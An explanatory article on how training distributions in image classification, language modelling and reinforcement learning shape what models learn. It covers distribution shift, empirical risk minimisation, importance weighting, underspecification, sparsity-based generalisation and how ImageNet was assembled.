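# Training distributions: how the data and environments used in training shape what an AI system learns

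## What a training distribution is in each of the three setups

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a general form of program, usually a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights), and an algorithm then changes the weights step by step until the program does well on the examples. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which those examples come. It determines which cases can appear in training and how often. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, a language model from passages of text, and a reinforcement-learning agent from records of its own attempts at a task. The same definition covers all three, but they differ a good deal in what counts as an example and in who or what produces it.

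### The distribution, the dataset and the cases met in use

Suppose a company wants a pet door that opens for cats and stays shut for dogs. Each training example is a pair: a picture x from the door's camera and a label y, "cat" or "dog". Write P(x, y) for the probability of getting picture x together with label y. An elementary rule of probability splits this into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

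The first factor, P(x), describes how often each kind of picture turns up, such as pictures taken at night, pictures that are out of focus, and pictures of long-haired breeds. The second, read as "the probability of y given x", describes how likely each answer is for a given picture. For a sharp picture of a cat, "cat" has a probability close to 1. For a blur that nine annotators in ten would call a dog, "dog" has a probability of 0.9 and "cat" has 0.1. The company can change the first factor by moving the cameras and the second by rewriting the annotators' instructions.

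Researchers never have P(x, y) itself, only a dataset, which is a finite sample from it. The textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that even the largest photograph collections are vanishingly small compared with the space of possible megapixel images. The gap between sample and distribution is widest for rare cases. If one picture in a million in the distribution shows a cat carrying a bird, a dataset of 100,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none.

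The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives more than zero probability. The cat with the bird lies inside the support. If the company's cameras ran only by day, night pictures lie outside it, and collecting more data in the same way will not add any. If night pictures are merely rare, a developer can correct for this by weighting each training picture by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. For example, if night pictures make up 1% of the training set and 20% of the pictures in use, each one counts 20 times. At 0% of the training set, the ratio is infinite and there are no night pictures to weight. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter from the same textbook project, states that this correction requires every case in the target distribution to have had a nonzero probability in training.

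Two other distributions are easy to confuse with the training distribution. The test distribution supplies the examples on which developers measure the finished system, and the deployment distribution supplies the cases the system meets in use. Developers commonly make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they have collected. The test distribution is then the same as the training distribution, and the score estimates performance on cases from that distribution, which are called in-distribution. Cases from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution, and such a test set provides no evidence about them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a face detector that does well on every benchmark but fails on close-ups, because the training set had no pictures in which a face filled the frame.

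### From examples to a rule

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search through the functions that a given network can compute. A loss function assigns larger numbers to worse predictions, and the search looks for weights with a low average loss over the training examples. Most searches use some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Training examples affect the weights only through this loss, so a kind of picture that appears more often influences the weights more often.

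Developers want a model to generalise, meaning to perform well on examples that were not in the training set. *Generalization* compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past papers, and the other learns patterns that give the right answer nine times in ten. The first student does better if the examiners reuse old questions, but can't answer new ones. A large network can also memorise, since it may have enough weights to fit any labels, even random ones. A low training loss is then poor evidence that the network has found a pattern, but it isn't evidence of failure either, so developers use held-out examples to check whether the network generalises.

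Predicting future performance from a test score relies on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, including future ones, comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that knowing one example gives no information about another. Both assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. Thirty frames from one second of video are nearly identical, so if a developer splits them between the training and test sets, the test measures memorization. Shopping habits change after Christmas, but a product recommender trained through the winter keeps suggesting Santa hats. Without some assumption that links the old distribution to the new one, a good score on the old one doesn't show how well the system will do on the new one.

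Even perfect i.i.d. data can fit more than one rule. If the cats in every training picture sit on the doorstep and the dogs stand on the lawn, "cat-shaped means cat" and "doorstep means cat" fit the examples equally well and score the same on a test set from that distribution. The doorstep is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method lead to one rule over others that fit equally well. The network's architecture, starting weights and update algorithm all contribute to this bias. The two rules give different answers only for a cat away from the doorstep or a dog on it, and both cases lie outside the training distribution's support.

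*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up in this position that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease.

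### One example in each setup

In image classification, one example is a grid of pixel values with a label such as "cat". A photographer or a camera produces the picture, and a human annotator usually labels it. The training signal is the mismatch between the label and the network's prediction. The designer can change where the pictures come from, which classes exist, how many pictures each class gets, what the annotators' instructions say and how disagreements are settled. IEEE's *Training data* lists ways to cut the cost of labelling, including small programs that assign labels automatically and "active learning", in which people label only the examples that an algorithm selects as most informative. Active learning saves money by moving P(x) away from the natural distribution of pictures. A dataset with exactly 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 classes also moves P(x), deliberately, because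 those classes are not equally common in the world.

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is treated as a token, the passage "The cat sat on the mat" gives five examples: "The" with the answer "cat", "The cat" with the answer "sat", and so on up to "The cat sat on the" with the answer "mat". In each example, x is the context and y is the next token. The text already contains the answers, so it needs no annotator. The lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe the procedure as taking a text, removing a word, having the network guess it and correcting the network by gradient descent. Whoever wrote the passage produced both x and y. Increasingly, other programs write the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text for the K2-Horizon models, an openly documented family.

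Unlike labelled photographs, text examples rarely have a single right answer. "The cat sat on the" can continue with "sofa" or "windowsill", so P(y | x) spreads over many tokens, while a clear photograph has essentially one label. Text examples from the same passage also overlap almost completely, so they are far from independent. The designer mainly controls which sources to include, what to filter out, how often to repeat a document, and the mixture weights, meaning the share of training tokens from each source.

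In reinforcement learning, an agent starts in a situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new situation. These steps repeat until the agent reaches an end state, which completes an episode. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as typical episodes. In a maze of four squares, the agent might start at the bottom left, move right for a reward of 0, then move up for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The complete record of an episode is called a trajectory. The training signal is the reward and the agent has no correct actions to copy, so the algorithm has to infer from many attempts which actions led to the reward.

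The environment supplies the situations and rewards in this record. The agent supplies the actions by following its current policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The designer can set the environment distribution (which mazes, with which starting squares), the reward rule and the length of an episode, but controls the visited situations only indirectly, because they also depend on the agent's actions. For example, an agent that always starts by moving right never collects data about the top-left square.

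A language model can also be such an agent. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the whole response as the episode. The reward is typically zero until the end, when it comes from a fixed check (such as whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests), from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a language model acting as judge.

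| | Image classification | Next-token prediction | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | A picture and its label | A context and the token after it | An episode of situations, actions and rewards |
| Who or what produces it | Photographers and annotators | Human writers and text-generating programs | The environment and the current policy |
| Training signal | Mismatch with the label | Probability the model gave to the actual next token | Reward |
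| What the designer can change | Picture sources, classes, class shares, labelling rules | Text sources, filters, repetition, mixture weights | Tasks or levels, starting situations, reward rule, episode length |

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it encounters in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it for labelled data as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y). It follows an earlier classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which names three kinds of shift and groups all others into a fourth category.

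In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. An example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then receives cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the network may have no useful rule for drawings.

In label shift, the shares of the answers, P(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. In July, when 1% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 7% chance of having flu. In January, when 10% of patients have flu, that chance is about 47%. A classifier trained on July's patients will badly underestimate it in January, even though the symptoms of flu haven't changed. A developer who knows the new share of flu patients can correct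 the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) that comes from a change in what the labels mean. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the right word for the same picture of a bottle depends on where the user lives. This is the hardest kind of shift to notice because the pictures can look exactly as they did in training while the right answers change, so detecting it requires fresh labels.

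A system can also cause its own distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases its decisions on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

### A language model's training as a sequence of distributions

Developers of language models deliberately change the distribution several times during training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes training as a series of phases, each with its own data and objective. Each phase starts from the final weights of the previous one.

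The first phase, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large and varied body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully selected mixture, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. For the same model, this mixture was 1.9 trillion tokens. The term "mid-training" has no settled definition and, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024.

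The distributions of neighbouring stages usually overlap. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, ordinary pretraining text still makes up 13% of the mixture at the start of mid-training and 9% at the end. A mid-training mixture can also overlap with the distribution of the tests. The mixture in *Closing the Loop* (2026) contains the training portions of several benchmarks, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. To keep test questions out of training, a filter removes any document that shares a run of thirteen tokens with one of them. The model still trains on other questions from the same distribution, so its later score on GSM8K is an in-distribution score.

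Post-training comes after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the data are prompts paired with good answers, and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies prompts, environments and a reward, and the model learns from the responses it writes.

Developers order these last steps differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe fine-tuning first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team takes its largest model straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, training a separate copy for each of five domains. It then merges the copies into one set of weights and finally fine-tunes the merged model to fill the remaining gaps. The stages can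 also be combined. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training with a unified scheme that adds mid-training text to the reinforcement-learning batches.

Within a training stage, the order of examples is mostly random, and developers may try to cancel its effect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the developers of the OLMo 2 models ran mid-training several times on the same mixture in different random orders, then averaged the resulting weights. The order of the stages, however, is part of the choice of distribution. Two developers with identical data can end up with different models if one of them saves the code for last, because each stage lowers the loss only on its own examples, and the model can lose what it learned earlier unless some of the earlier data stays in the mixture. Order matters even more in reinforcement learning, where the model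 writes its own training examples, because what it has already learned determines which responses it tries and therefore which ones the reward can reinforce.

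## How the frequency of examples sets what training minimises, and what it leaves open

The frequency of a kind of example affects a network only through its share of the average training loss. Sometimes changing that share by a few percentage points changes which rule the network learns. In other cases, a developer can weight one class 256 times as heavily as the other and get much the same network.

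### The average that training lowers

Let f(x) be the model's prediction for input x, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when the correct answer is y. The expected loss, also called the risk, is the average loss over the whole training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

E means an average in which each case counts in proportion to its probability. Researchers have only a dataset, so they minimise the empirical risk, which is the average over its n examples:

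R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + ... + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). R̂ approaches R as the dataset grows if the model is fixed in advance, but R̂ is usually lower than R for a model trained on those same examples.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If a share s₁ of the examples is of one kind, a share s₂ of another, and so on, then

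gradient of R̂ = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ...

where g₁ is the average gradient over examples of the first kind. Suppose that 99% of the pet door's training pictures show daytime and 1% show night. While the network does equally badly on both, the day pictures account for about 99% of each update. But g₁ shrinks as the network improves on day pictures. With the usual loss for two classes, an example pushes on the network's output score in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability that the network gave to the right label. Once day pictures get a probability of 0.99 and night pictures still get 0.1, the day pictures in a batch of 100 contribute 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the single night picture contributes 0.9. A network with enough capacity can therefore still learn the rare kind, only later.

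### What the ideal learner outputs

The usual loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label or next token. Take a single input x. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y in the training distribution, and q(y) the model's probability for it. The average loss on that input splits into two parts:

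−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy measures how uncertain the answer is in the data, and no model can reduce it. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the conditional probabilities of the training distribution.

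If nine in ten annotators would label the blurry picture "dog" and the tenth would label it "cat", the entropy of the labels is 0.325, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 reaches that average loss. A model that gives "dog" 0.99 has an average loss of 0.470, because its loss on the tenth annotator's label is very high. A model that gives "dog" 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693.

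Averaging over all inputs gives

R(f) = Σ P(x) × [entropy at x + KL divergence at x]

A model flexible enough to set its output separately for every input can bring each KL divergence to zero, so its ideal output for a picture is the same whether that picture appears once in ten cases or once in a million. A less flexible model can reduce the divergence on some inputs only by increasing it on others, and P(x) determines how much weight each input gets in that trade-off. Outside the support, P(x) is zero, so the model's outputs there don't affect the risk.

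In a finite dataset, nearly every photograph appears once, with one label, so a network can bring the training loss almost to zero by giving a probability close to 1 to each recorded label, including the wrong ones. It gives a label a probability of 0.9 for a blur only if it treats many similar blurs alike instead of memorising each one. Memorising is harder with text, because short contexts recur many times with different continuations. No model can give both "mat" and "sofa" a probability of 1 after the same words, so it minimises the loss on such a context by matching how often each one follows.

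### Cows, camels and two cues

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels. The background is one cue to the animal, since 95% of the pictures show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The animal's shape is a second cue. It points to the right animal in 90% of pictures, wherever they were taken, because some animals are partly hidden or face away from the camera. The cues are independent given the animal, so among pictures of cows, for example, the shape cue is right as often on sand as on grass.

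A learner that can use only one cue does best with the background, which is right 95% of the time, while shape is right 90% of the time. An ideal learner that can use both cues still follows the background when they conflict. For example, the chance that a picture has a grass background and a camel-like shape is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 if the animal is a cow, and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 if it is a camel. The odds are therefore 19 to 9 in favour of "cow", a probability of about 68%.

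If the background matches the animal in only 80% of the training pictures, the one-cue learner switches to shape. For the same grass background and camel-like shape, the chances become 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for a cow and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for a camel. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of "camel", or about 69%.

| Background matches in training | One cue | Both cues, when they conflict | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where background is uninformative |
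|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Background | Background (68%) | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | Shape | Shape (69%) | 90% | 90% |

The switch comes at 90%, where the cues are equally reliable. Going from 95% to 90% means raising the share of animals on the "wrong" background from 5% to 10%. Near the switch, a small change in the mixture reverses the answer on every picture in which the cues conflict, but barely changes accuracy on the training distribution.

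At 95%, the learner with both cues gives every picture the same label as the background rule, so the two have the same accuracy. The learner with both cues has a lower cross-entropy, about 0.12 compared with 0.20 for background alone, because it assigns its label a probability of 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't. Training on cross-entropy therefore rewards learning shape, but a developer who looks only at the predicted labels can't tell that the learner uses it.

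*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls cases like the 95% one structural failures, because a model that ignores the spurious feature can't reach the best possible score on the training distribution. Its example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have used information that wasn't in the photograph, so the best predictor of the label had to use the ink. A larger dataset from the same clinics would contain the same association. Researchers have measured similar reliance on backgrounds and textures in ordinary photographs.

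### When reweighting examples changes the result

A developer who can't collect more camels on grass might count the existing ones more heavily, as with the pet door's rare night pictures. The name for this correction is importance weighting. If p is the training distribution and q the target distribution, weights of q(x)/p(x) make the average loss come out as if the examples had come from q:

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × loss(x)

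The background becomes uninformative in the cow and camel set if each picture with a matching background gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each picture with the other background gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. Both kinds of learner then use shape. Weighting works here because every available rule gets some pictures wrong, so the weights determine which rule has the lowest weighted error. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The line can't pass through every point, and giving some points more weight moves it closer to them.

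Weights also matter where classes overlap. Suppose nine of ten identical blurry images are labelled "dog" and the other is labelled "cat". If a developer multiplies the weight of cats by nine, the ideal predicted probability of "dog" for that image falls from 0.9 to 0.5. No positive weight changes the ideal output for a sharp picture of a cat that every annotator labels the same way.

A large network can often fit every training example, and then it no longer has to accept errors on one class to avoid errors on another. Byrd and Lipton tested whether class weighting still matters in this case, using a convolutional network (a standard design for images) and 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. They tried 17 class weightings between 256:1 and 1:256 and trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share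 of test pictures that a network labelled "dog" followed the class weighting, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a given test picture, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These two figures aren't fully comparable, because each weighting's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random variation.

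The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. For an example that the network already classifies correctly, the loss is roughly e^(−sm). Here m, the margin, measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, and s is the overall scale of the network's outputs. If the example has weight w, its loss is

w × e^(−sm) = e^(−s × [m − (ln w)/s])

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln w)/s. Since ln 256 is about 5.5, a weight of 256 is equivalent to moving the example by 0.55 at s = 10, but by only 0.0055 at s = 1,000. Once a network separates all the training examples, a larger s always lowers the loss, so s keeps growing and the effect of the weights shrinks.

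Soudry and colleagues had proved in 2017 that a linear classifier trained in this way on separable data approaches the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how often each appears. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a theory of the same fading in deep networks and traced it to the implicit bias of gradient descent, the update algorithm's own contribution to inductive bias.

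This process is slow. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, training with the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect margins and the balance between the training and target distributions. The fading of the weights' effect also depends on the network fitting all its data, so it gives little evidence about a language model that sees most of its text once and whose contexts recur with different continuations.

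One response was to change the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem to losses that fall exponentially as the margin grows, including cross-entropy, and proposes losses that fall as a power of the margin. Suppose the loss is 1/(sm)². A weight of 256 then gives 256/(sm)² = 1/(sm/16)², which is the same as dividing the margin by 16. That factor doesn't depend on the scale s, so the weight's effect doesn't fade as s grows. The paper found that importance weighting works better with such losses, even when the model is large enough to fit all the training data.

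Regularisation, a penalty or restriction that discourages some solutions, is another way to keep s from growing. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation (a penalty on the squared size of a network's weights) restored part of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They had expected this because dropout doesn't penalise large network weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they couldn't establish. With L2, the influence of the class weights depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose that strength for this purpose.

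Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to a broad family of methods that update the example weights during training. They proved that large models trained with these methods end up close to the model from ordinary ERM, and that regularisation doesn't help if it leaves training accuracy nearly unchanged. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that regularisation restores the influence of the weights mainly when it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting some of its examples, so that it must again trade some errors against others.

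Removing examples had a different effect from weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of the cat or dog class, the trained networks assigned more test pictures to the larger class, and weights meant to offset the imbalance did not correct this. A deleted picture no longer constrains the boundary between the classes in its part of the input space. For the same reason, 500 different pictures of camels on grass can teach a network something that five pictures weighted 100 times each can't, because the network can memorise five pictures.

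### Rules that tie on the training distribution

In the 95% example, the training distribution favours the wrong rule. If both cues were always right, it would favour neither rule, as with the cats on the doorstep.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same score on held-out examples from the training distribution. They start with a textbook epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about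 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They then looked for the same problem in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

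All 50 networks lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated pictures, so what they shared (the data, architecture and training method) accounts for most of the drop, not the seed. The variation between copies also depended on the type of shift, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for a change in brightness.

In other cases, the differences between seeds mattered more in practice. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from the four camera types in their training data but varied more on photographs from a fifth type. When 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT judged whether two sentences had similar meanings, they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The copies also linked professions to men or women, and the correlation between the strength of those links and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could not tell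 from a copy's accuracy score where it fell in that range.

These experiments date from 2020 and use small networks by current standards, but a larger training set doesn't remove the problem by itself. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 30 copies of a model pretrained on 300 million pictures. Accuracy on altered pictures was much higher, but the standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was still 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures and only 0.09 on ordinary ones. The same kind of tie can arise in reinforcement learning, between the intended goal and a proxy goal that earns nearly the same reward.

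### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. In every training picture, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network could learn to name the animal shown, or it could learn to do so only when the pixel is red and to name the other animal when it is yellow. Both rules are perfect on the training distribution, and a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first, but the second is wrong on every picture with a yellow top-left pixel.

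Nobody expects a real classifier to fail in this way. An obvious explanation is that the second rule is needlessly complicated, but which rule is simpler depends on the terms used to describe the world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1946. He defined "grue" to mean green until some future date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" to mean the reverse. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "Grue" sounds complicated in English, but in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, "green" needs the longer definition.

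Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that inputs come divided into features, such as pixels or columns in a table, and by counting how many of them a rule uses. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. For emeralds, with time and type of stone as the two features, "green" uses only the type of stone and "grue" uses both. Their theorem applies when the true rule is k-sparse and the number of training examples is at least roughly

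(d + k log n)/ε

Here ε is the error that the developer is willing to accept, and d measures how flexible rules on k features can be. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all the examples then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any other distribution in which the features used by the learned rule or the true rule behave as they did in training. All the other features can change completely, because changing a feature that neither rule uses can't make the two rules disagree more often. Having to find the relevant features among many others adds little to the number of examples needed, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

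The condition covers the features of both rules because the rule that flips its answer on yellow depends on the pixel. If the pixel's colour changes, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to that rule. Also, if background and shape each count as a single feature, "grass means cow" is as sparse as "cow-shaped means cow", so a learner that prefers simple rules could learn either.

To illustrate the effect of sparsity, Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear model on census data to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many the model used. With about 102 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702, it was 87.6% on Californians but only 77.3% on Texans. A developer with only Californian data would have seen no reason to prefer the sparser model.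 A model with eight columns scored 81.7% in Texas, so using too few also hurt. The experiment shows an association but doesn't test the theorem directly, because the researchers compared the states one column at a time, and the theorem concerns how the relevant features vary together.

### Where the missing information can come from

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) make this argument with curves in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Between −π and π, sin(x) nearly matches a certain degree-nine polynomial, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A network trained on values of the sine between −π and π had an average error of 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. Outside the training range, it followed neither function and levelled off into a different smooth curve.

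They also prove a limit on any method that chooses between two such candidates using data from the training range alone. If the candidates differ by a typical amount ε there, and each of n measurements has random noise of typical size σ, then for at least one of the two the method is right with probability no higher than

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 this is Φ(0.5), or 69%, when a coin flip would give 50%. With n = 10,000 it is almost 100%, so the bound permits a method that is nearly always right. More data can therefore separate candidates that differ even slightly within the range, and only candidates that agree exactly stay tied forever. The sine experiment had no noise, so this limit didn't apply to it. The information was in the data, and the network still didn't use it to continue the curve correctly.

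When Aguilar and colleagues gave the same type of network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, the error between π and 3π fell from 155.9% to 0.3%, while the training error stayed the same. The new inputs repeat every 2π, so points outside the training range look like points inside it, and the network no longer has to extrapolate.

This suggests that underspecification may be less of a problem for real systems, because their architecture, pretraining, augmentation and input format also shape what they do outside the support of the training distribution. Architecture has an effect even when the designer has no particular continuation in mind. The network in the sine experiment used a smooth activation function that flattens at both ends, and its predictions levelled off. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on the common ReLU networks, which consist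 of linear pieces. Far from the data, such a network continues its outermost piece in a straight line, so it can extrapolate a straight line correctly but not a parabola.

A designer can also build a specific assumption into the architecture. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network to add numbers of up to 16 digits and reports perfect accuracy on million-digit numbers. The network applies one small rule at every position and repeats it until the digits stop changing, much as a person carries from column to column. The paper is a single-author preprint that makes much broader claims about generalisation, but its addition result illustrates how an architecture can supply what the examples leave open. The architecture required every column to work the same way, which the training examples could not have established for columns beyond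 the sixteenth.

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. For example, a developer can cut out the cows and camels and paste them onto random backgrounds. Some of the new pictures show camels on grass, so those cases now have a nonzero probability in training. The developer has supplied the fact that a camel on grass is still a camel, which the original photographs didn't show.

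In pretraining, the information comes from other data. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same stretch of sine wave to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, and its error beyond that stretch was 8.9%. But TimesFM also predicted a wave when the data came from the polynomial. Pretraining had given it a preference for repeating patterns, which helped only when the pattern repeated. Input format can matter as much. Adding sine and cosine columns to the input of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, cut its error from 226.2% to 0.1% without changing its weights.

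The same approach worked on medical images. A tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on slides from those hospitals (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random tumour sample above a random healthy one). On slides from another hospital, which used a different staining process, the AUC was 0.754. Standardising the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised it to 0.984. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, so the improvement required a suitable transformation, not just any change of colour.

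Rocha and colleagues object that such repairs work only where a person has already chosen the right structure, and experiments by Aguilar and colleagues show that a partly wrong choice can give poor results outside the training range. In one test with repeating inputs, features whose frequency was off by 10% gave an error of 0.258 outside that range, compared with 0.008 for the correct features. Inside the range, the wrong features did slightly better, with an error of 0.004 against 0.008. In another test, applying the correct transformation to only some of four interacting inputs gave worse results outside the range than applying none.

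Held-out data from the same distribution can't reliably reveal such mistakes, but a small amount of data from just outside it sometimes can. Aguilar and colleagues compared two methods for selecting among four sets of input features for the sine problem, running each method 300 times. With cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, they selected the sine and cosine features in 81.3% of trials and polynomials in the rest. When they instead tested each set on a narrow strip just outside the training range, they selected the sine and cosine features every time.

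## Image classification: how collecting and labelling pictures decides which features are learned

The makers of an image dataset decide much of what a classifier will learn when they choose the classes, the search terms used to find candidate pictures, and the instructions for the people who check those pictures. ImageNet, which dates from the late 2000s, is a well-documented case. Researchers have rebuilt parts of it, relabelled it and altered its pictures, and their results show the effects of some of these individual choices.

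### The making of ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's pictures were collected and labelled. The full collection holds about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 classes. The version that most researchers use has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, which usually serve as the test set.

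ImageNet's builders took the 1,000 classes for its classification challenge from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so crane the bird and crane the machine are separate classes. They chose classes so that none contains another, and dropped some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and 120 of the 1,000 have been dog breeds since then. Features that separate one terrier from another therefore lower the loss on roughly an eighth of the training pictures. The pictures can also contain objects that aren't on the list, but those objects are never used as labels.

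Next, the builders searched the web for pictures of each class by sending WordNet's synonyms to several search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added longer queries ("whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This found more pictures, and more varied ones, but only those posted online near the right words, so a photograph of a whippet captioned "Bella at the beach" had little chance of being included.

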